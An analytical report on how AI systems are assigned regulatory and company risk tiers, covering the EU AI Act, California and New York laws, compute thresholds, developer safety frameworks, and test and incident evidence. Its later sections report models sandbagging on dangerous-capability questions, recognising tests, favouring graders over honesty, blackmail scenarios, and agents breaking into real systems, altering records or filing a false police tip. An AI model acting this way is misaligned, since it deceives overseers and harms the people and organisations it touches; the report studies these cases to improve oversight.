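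The register gives regulators the list of exempted systems they need in order to check a random sample. But it will be incomplete, because a provider who concludes that its system isn't covered by Annex III at all has no exemption to register. Annex III covers systems that score people's creditworthiness, for example, but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If a lender's supplier described a scoring tool as fraud detection, the tool would not appear in the register.

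The amendments also narrow the product route. Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception is a useful safeguard because it depends on what could happen rather than on what the provider calls the software or intended it to do.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can go on selling identical units without new obligations. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the rule gives providers an incentive to release early and then avoid redesigns, including ones that might make the product safer.

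The main reason for the delay was that the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Those bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The law also required the Commission to issue classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but a draft didn't appear until May. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

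Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and lawmakers only delayed those demands. The changes kept the basic method of classification, including the list, the exemption and the provider's role. The delay makes this method harder to judge, because there will be no data on how providers classify their systems under binding rules until 2028 at the earliest.

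### The case for and against self-assignment

The best argument for letting providers assign the tier is that they know what data the system uses, what it was built to do and which customers are buying it. An official would have to learn all this from them anyway. There will also be far more systems than officials can examine. If every listed use needed prior approval, harmless tools would wait in the same queue as dangerous ones, and an understaffed regulator might approve them all after a quick look. A written assessment also provides a dated record of the provider's account, which an investigator can later compare with internal emails or test results.

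The argument against letting providers choose their own tier is that they save money by choosing a lighter one. Banks with the same incentive understated the risk of their loans. AI providers will face weaker checks than the banks did, because the reasons for an exemption stay in the provider's files unless someone asks for them.

The penalties may not make up for this. Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system is misclassified must evaluate it, and can order the provider to comply. The provider faces a fine if it ignores the order, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system in order to avoid the rules. Intent is hard to prove, as the fentanyl and device cases showed. A provider that has a plausible excuse and complies when ordered to may pay little more than if it had complied at the start, and will have saved the cost in the meantime.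 Authorities might still use the Act's general penalties for infringements, but the provider would have grounds to argue that it made an honest mistake.

Self-assignment seems defensible for the large number of minor systems if someone regularly checks a sample. The Act lets authorities carry out "appropriate checks" using the database, but it doesn't require them to check a particular number of systems or choose any at random. Whether the exemption works will depend largely on how each country staffs its authority. The EU's AI Office has sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, so it will oversee most chatbots from the largest developers.

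### Changes approved in advance

A high-risk system must go through a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's text defines this as a change the provider did not plan for in its first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation don't count.

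This definition fits exempted systems badly because it compares the changed system with an initial conformity assessment, which exempted systems never had. If an exempted system's purpose changes, the provider may have to classify it again. But if the system only becomes more capable and its users begin to rely on its output, its risk can rise while every official description of it remains accurate.

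A customer can also move a system into the high-risk tier. An employer who sets up a general chatbot to screen job applicants takes over the provider's duties. The original developer must then help, for instance by sharing documentation and known failure modes. It is exempt if it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so developers have a reason to say this in their terms of use.

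The FDA has a stricter version of advance planning for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

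Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, and expects to retrain it for new makes of scanner. Its plan might name the types of scanner, set the number of new test images, and require the software to find at least 90% of the strokes in them. The company could then release a retrained version that finds 93%, but not one that finds 87%. It would need a new application if it wanted the software to look for tumours as well.

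The plan resembles the EU's exception for predetermined changes, but the FDA reviews the plan, while under the AI Act most providers of listed uses would in effect approve their own. The method works only when the manufacturer can list the changes and define a good result. Nobody training a general-purpose model can list everything the next version will be able to do, so a developer could at most commit to a set of tests and to a response if the model fails them.

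### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act classifies general-purpose models separately from the systems that use them. The top tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in this tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It would consider the model's size, training data, test results, degree of autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered EU businesses can use the model.

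A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to convince the Commission. Under Article 6(3), by contrast, the provider's view prevails unless an authority finds a reason to intervene. Once a model has been designated, its developer can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal.

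Developers in this tier must test their models, including with adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. They can use the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code leaves each developer to define its own risk tiers in a safety framework.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the modification would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Very few modifications are that large, so the rule spares small firms that make harmless adaptations. It also misses some dangerous modifications, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests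 can take a tiny fraction of that compute.

### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and includes compute used for later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with their affiliates.

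These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Smaller developers above the compute line still have to publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Incident reports are normally due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

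The revenue test measures whether a company can afford the paperwork, and is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. For example, a well-funded start-up with a very powerful model and few customers would have the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, so the law now mainly requires disclosure.

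The federal government has moved away from compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the two states' thresholds remain unless Congress or the courts override them.

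### Compute as a measure of risk

Regulators like to use training compute for practical reasons. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so regulators can assign a tier before the model exists. Auditors can check the amount used against bills and hardware logs. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without anyone having to judge their intentions. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

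For many language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and exceed the threshold, though it would be almost equally capable.

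A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> in about three years and four months. A model with a dangerous ability could then fall below both thresholds, while many models above them would be ordinary by that time. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold without a new law, but this helps only if it acts in time.

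Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. A developer can make a model more capable with little extra training compute by letting it reason for longer before it answers, or by training a small model on a large one's output. Specialised biology models may be risky at a fraction of the compute. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no compute threshold, because the boundary moves as models gain new tools, permissions and operating environments. This describes the risk better, but a regulator can't apply it without tests and someone to interpret them, and a developer could reasonably dispute the result.

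Compute therefore works best as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold has to test it, and the results should determine what happens next. The EU comes closest to this, because developers can rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold belongs in the tier, and the Commission can designate models below it. California and New York have no equivalent way to bring a smaller model into the tier.

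### The companies' own tiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish their capability thresholds in a safety framework. They revise these frameworks often, sometimes more than once a year, so it matters which version a promise comes from.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier counts as "High" and needs adequate safeguards before release. One that could open new routes counts as "Critical" and needs them during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework requires a new assessment for a new frontier model, for an update with an unexpectedly large jump in ability, and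 for a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as a release of its weights.

That version loosened the framework. It stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category. It also allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

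Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also considers whether a model might undermine human control. The manipulation category was new in that version. Testers use early-warning thresholds below the critical levels to give the company time to prepare. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews whether it has reduced the risks enough before releasing it. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

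Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed the most. Earlier versions tied specific safety levels to capability thresholds and committed the company to pause training or deployment if it could not meet the required level. They also required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of further improvements. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause and separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company instead promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

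Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. This could well be true, but it undermines the idea of a capability threshold, because if safeguards depend on what competitors do, a model with the same abilities can be treated differently from one month to the next. The risk reports do help outsiders, since they provide reasoning that others can criticise.

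These frameworks have an advantage over the laws because they directly measure what a model can do. Their weakness is that one company writes the tests, runs them, interprets the results and can change the rules. California's law limits this slightly by penalizing large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. But a developer still chooses its own thresholds, and can lawfully lower them if it publishes and explains the change.

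### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the duties described so far begin when a model or system reaches customers. That makes sense for a drug, which can do little harm in storage. An unreleased AI model can still do harm, because it can already be writing its developer's software, running experiments and using the internet before outsiders know it exists. If the legal duties start at release, a developer can also avoid them by holding back the models that worry its staff most.

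The AI Act is unclear about AI that a company uses only internally. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act does cover a company's own use of AI systems, so software that a developer uses to evaluate its employees would be high-risk once the rules apply. The duties for general-purpose models, however, fall on the provider, which the Act defines as someone who places the model on the market. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, also leaves out models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

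Some duties start before a model is sold. A developer that plans to sell a model must notify the Commission once it knows that training will cross 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the model's life as beginning with the main training run. But a developer with no plans to sell could argue that it isn't a provider.

California's SB 53 goes further, covering a developer once it starts training a model above the threshold. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human control. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections that the office could use to check the summary. Company frameworks address some of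 the same risks. OpenAI's includes safeguards for Critical models during development, and Google DeepMind's includes reviews of large internal deployments. In both cases, the company's own employees decide whether an internal model is safe enough to use.

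## What tests and incidents show about AI tier assignments

The employees who assign a model to a risk tier rely mainly on tests of what it can do. Once people start using the model, incidents provide a second kind of evidence. In a test, the developer controls the conditions and knows how many times the model tried and failed. An incident shows real harm, but usually nobody outside the company knows how many times the model did the same sort of task without trouble.

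### From test scores to a tier

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, explains how test results put a model in a tier. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

OpenAI based its tests on past cyberattacks that did severe damage. It found that each had required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack on a large scale or avoid discovery. It then matched a test to each skill and set a threshold for each test.

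| Test | Skill | Scoring | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Success within 12 attempts | About equal | About equal |
| 34 real weaknesses in web applications | Consistency | Average over three attempts | 87% | 90% |
| 15 simulated networks | Complete attacks | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

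GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI doesn't regard passing as proof that a model is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for example, have less clutter than real ones and no defenders. But it could no longer rule out that the model was High, so it chose the higher tier.

The margins were small for such an important decision. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex stayed out of the High tier because it wasn't consistent enough, but on the consistency test the two models differ by about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The gap is larger on the simulated networks, with 12 scenarios solved instead of eight, but that is still a difference of only four. OpenAI's advisory group and leadership also consider other evidence, and with results this close, the tier assignment depends heavily on their judgement.

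Tests of the same ability can also give conflicting results. Every model OpenAI compared scored above the typical expert's 22% on a set of virology questions, but below the typical expert's 42% on questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Despite these mixed results, OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology.

Anthropic made a similar precautionary choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter level at the time, before determining whether the model needed it. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this was the only sensible reading of the evidence, because a developer that might soon need the safeguards needs them now. This approach accepts some unnecessary scrutiny to avoid a dangerous mistake, as does the German rule that keeps a trial out of the lowest class after a single unfavourable answer. It works only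 if the test results are high enough to raise doubt about whether the lower level is sufficient.

### Why a score can be too low

A capability test measures the model together with the instructions and software the testers give it. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated network attacks and recorded an 86% success rate. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which Irregular ran with its own software, scored 100%. The scores can't establish whether the newer model was weaker at these tasks or the software explains the gap. GPT-5.3-Codex also often gave up or asked for hints, and Irregular restarted it when it did. Counting each of those attempts as a failure would have lowered its score.

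Refusals cause a similar problem. GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer fully on 30% of one set of biology questions, which lowered its score. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right. Its raw score is 56%, but someone who got past the refusals might get correct answers to about 80% of all the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides on a tier, which would give this model 86%. That probably overstates the model's ability, but for a safety decision, overstating it is better than understating it.

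A test can also stop distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI no longer reports results on its school-level and university-level hacking puzzles because models are now too good at them. Even on the professional puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, though it was clearly stronger in the simulated networks. A developer that used only the puzzles would have seen no improvement and might have left the model in the lower tier.

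Sometimes a model is released before the right test for it exists. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covers a risk assessment in which Anthropic used newly developed tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and on Opus 4.5, which had been on sale since November 2025 and in use by customers for more than two months. Both models were more open to harmful misuse than Anthropic had wanted in some settings where they operated a computer, including small contributions to work on chemical weapons. Anthropic considered the risk low but not negligible.

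### Models that recognise a test

Developers test what a model can do and also how it behaves, for instance whether it will blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The behavioral results are less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested.

Anthropic left the full results of three such scenarios out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, because Haiku had often stated that it thought they were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company suspected that the model also recognised tests when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent real situations. Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the company's tests of this kind, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That score is weak evidence of how the model would behave outside a test, because it may have recognised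 that it was being tested.

Good results on old scenarios also don't rule out new problems. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but describes other failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for tier assignment if the model then underperforms on questions about dangerous abilities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on biology and chemistry questions, and in some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A model could lower its own tier this way, which a drug cannot do. Apollo found low overall rates of hidden deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI still kept the model in the High tier for biology, but a developer relying on those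 questions alone might have been misled.

Training may make models attend more to whatever scores them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. One copy learned that the grader, an automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced tasks they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

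| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. Across 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader tended to grow during training, while its relative preferences among other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

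These versions had no safety training, and o3 is an old model, so the figures don't measure how released products behave. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognise a comparison between graders and users as a test when it appears in their instructions, which is partly why the researchers used training to instil the beliefs.

The experiment still weakens the case for relying on good behaviour in tests. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be graded will pass the same tests as one that would behave well anyway. ADAMON could at least keep sites from knowing which monitoring plan they were on, but it is harder to hide a test from a model that has learned to recognise tests.

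### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can assign a model to a suitably high tier and still be accused of leaving out the required safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made this complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity capability, in case the model itself acts deceptively or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a release could be illegal even if the model never harmed anyone.

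OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the extra safeguards apply only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found, through its tests and its internal advisory group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

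Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also said the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI's position is harder to defend because its own system card describes the model as suited to long-running tasks and cites the simulated-network results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement doesn't prove that the model had reached whatever level would require the safeguards, but OpenAI judged hacking ability and autonomy by different standards of proof. It chose the higher tier for hacking ability because it could not rule out the danger, yet it concluded that the danger from autonomy was absent,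 even though its autonomy tests were admittedly substitutes. Applying the hacking standard to autonomy would probably have required the safeguards.

The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its test results. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which their models, working as agents, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

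In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

OpenAI published six other cases in September, the first under a new disclosure framework that Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, covers the latest four, which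 involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. (This rating describes how serious an incident was, and has nothing to do with the Critical tier for a model's abilities.)

Anthropic's most serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The false instructions may not fully explain the attacks. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked,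 while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic considers the models misaligned but says they kept to the exercise they had been given. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs them to attack anything.

Something similar happened when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, except that the institute had deliberately left internet access enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

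The false police tip involved much less skill. Anthropic had set Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

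The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in their own statement.

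The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company's new tool blocked every case the company had described. This is encouraging, but the tool has not yet been shown to work on problems its builders didn't have in mind. The site-monitoring program had the same limitation, because researchers tested it on distortions of their own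 design.

### Whether a higher tier would have helped

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under ASL-2, the lower of the two levels it was then using. The extra measures that came with ASL-3 were meant to prevent theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic designed them to affect only a very narrow range of requests. They would not have stopped Haiku from filling in a web form. ASL-2 may well have been the right tier for the risks the levels were designed to address, but they did not cover this risk.

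| Incident | Model and safeguards | Did the tier cover the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to police | Claude Haiku 4.5, ASL-2 | No. The next level up dealt mainly with weapons and theft of the model |
| Intrusions during tests by a partner | Claude models including Mythos 5 and an early Opus 4.6, without the cybersecurity safeguards of released models | Partly. Safeguards against hacking existed, but were off for the tests |
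| Unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's test | Claude Mythos 5, also without those safeguards | Partly, for the same reason |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | An OpenAI agent | Partly. OpenAI's High tier for hacking is about ability to attack on a large scale |

Testers have good reason to switch safeguards off, since they can learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every request. But without safeguards, the tests that determine a model's tier can be more dangerous than ordinary use. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January 2026, before Anthropic released the model.

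OpenAI's tiers fit the Medicare breach poorly. A model counts as High for cybersecurity if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, and breaking into one portal may take much less ability. The safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute are more relevant to the breach because they were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. However, the breach doesn't settle that dispute, since the complaint concerned one model and the breach happened four months later.

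Developers designed the tiers for catastrophes, and none of these incidents was one. The tiers might be working as intended while smaller harms occur outside them. The incidents are consistent with this but don't confirm it, because catastrophes are rare, the record is short, and several of these cases went unnoticed for months.

The agents all had access to real systems and the freedom to act on them. Simple precautions, such as cutting off the internet when a test doesn't need it, forbidding form submissions, or having someone check what the agent did that day, would have helped at any tier. These belong in minimum oversight because a weak model with a web browser can send a false tip as easily as a strong one.

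Faster checking would also make the reporting rules more useful. California's 15-day deadline starts when an incident is discovered, so it has little effect if discovery takes months. Anthropic, for example, found the January intrusion in August.

### Incident counts without usage figures

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how much people use its agents, how often something goes wrong, and what share of the problems the company finds and publishes. OpenAI's 19 published cases therefore do not show that its agents misbehave often, or more often than another company's.

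| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 3.8 | 40 |
| Incidents that occurred | 38 | 40 |
| Share found and published | 50% | 10% |
| Published incidents | 19 | 4 |

Developer B's agents misbehave about ten times as often as Developer A's, but Developer A looks worse because it has more users and searches harder for misbehavior. Regulators face the same difficulty with voluntary reports of drug reactions, though they have sales figures to estimate use. The dates of incidents can also mislead. Most of OpenAI's cases come from May or June, which could mean that its agents were worse then, that people were using them more, or that the company searched those months most thoroughly.

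The UK institute's test gives a rate because it also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. The rate is nine out of 43, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. It applies only to Mythos 5 doing a hacking exercise with internet access and without safeguards, so it is not an estimate for an agent doing something else, such as booking a flight.

An incident rate can mislead even when its denominator is published. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three intrusions, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four intrusions in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. This rate is more than 2,500 times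 lower than the first, mainly because the larger collection includes huge numbers of transcripts in which the model had no chance to break into anything. A useful rate would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs in which that kind of harm was possible.

The larger search also has limits. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated first stage had flagged. The search found all four known intrusions again, but four cases are a small test. A search that catches 47% of intrusions would have about a 5% chance of catching all four.

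Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs affected. Developers keep the logs needed to calculate these figures. If they published the figures with each batch of incidents, outsiders could see whether models in higher tiers cause more trouble than those in lower tiers.

### What incident databases can show

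Public databases collect AI incidents mostly from news reports, so they have the same gaps as the news, plus some of their own. The OECD's monitor identifies incidents automatically. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, combines intrusions into three organisations' systems, so counting entries gives one incident where counting victims gives three. Anthropic disclosed its fourth case about a week after the entry's date.

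Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used another collection, the AI Incident Database, to examine whether the oversight that rules call for was visible when systems failed. They started with 1,365 incidents and kept the 1,123 that were from 2020–2026 and relevant to oversight after release. Removing deliberate misuse and misinformation left 568, and removing scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and similar cases left 480. The final sample, about a third of the database, leaves out many of the ways people use AI to hurt each other.

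For each incident, software searched the reports for keywords suggesting that a company had monitored the system, reported the problem or withdrawn the product. In 77% of incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act describes, and in 99.6% it found no evidence of a data-protection impact assessment. These figures partly measure what journalists write about. A reporter covering a faulty facial-recognition arrest has little reason to mention whether someone filed an impact assessment, and most companies don't publish them. The Act's monitoring duties for listed high-risk uses also don't apply until December 2027, so a company without a monitoring plan in 2022 broke no such rule. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from a legal violation.

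Of the 24 incidents that a company's own monitoring detected, they classed 87.5% as at least partly compliant with the Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. They project from this that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85% if companies monitored their systems proactively.

The researchers made that projection by applying the rate for the 24 incidents to every incident. The study did not observe any company improving after it introduced monitoring. The researchers warn that the projection can't establish cause and effect, since companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix quietly.

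They also don't mention a circularity in how they judged compliance with the monitoring rule. One of their two criteria was how the incident came to light, so an incident that a company's monitoring detected counts as evidence of monitoring almost by definition. The difference is much smaller, 96% against 58%, under a voluntary US framework that also covers other duties, such as responding to the problem and withdrawing the system.

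The study also cannot show whether monitoring prevents harm, because the database leaves out systems whose monitoring prevented an incident. The same weakness affects the tiers that Mumtaz and colleagues propose. They base the tiers on how often evidence of compliance was missing in each category of incident, not on how much harm systems in that category do.

In the database, journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts brought 95% of these incidents to light. The true share is probably lower for the reason above, but a regulator that relied only on companies' own reports would have missed many cases that outsiders found.

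### How closely people supervise their agents

Tier assignments are often based on the assumption that a person will catch the model's errors. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and OpenAI tells customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed action, refuse unauthorised ones, and pause risky or unclear ones until a person approves them. There is much less evidence about what users actually do than about what they are told to do.

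Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop checking each step in advance and watch for trouble instead. That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, whose mistakes a programmer can usually undo, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that submits forms to the police. The data come from one company's product and don't show how many harmful actions users caught or missed.

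Users can also run a model under different conditions from those in which its developer assessed it. By default, OpenAI's Codex agents have no network access and can edit files only in the current project. But users can turn on internet access for a project, and users who run the agent on their own computers can approve commands that run outside the protected environment. These choices may be reasonable, but they can cause tier drift.

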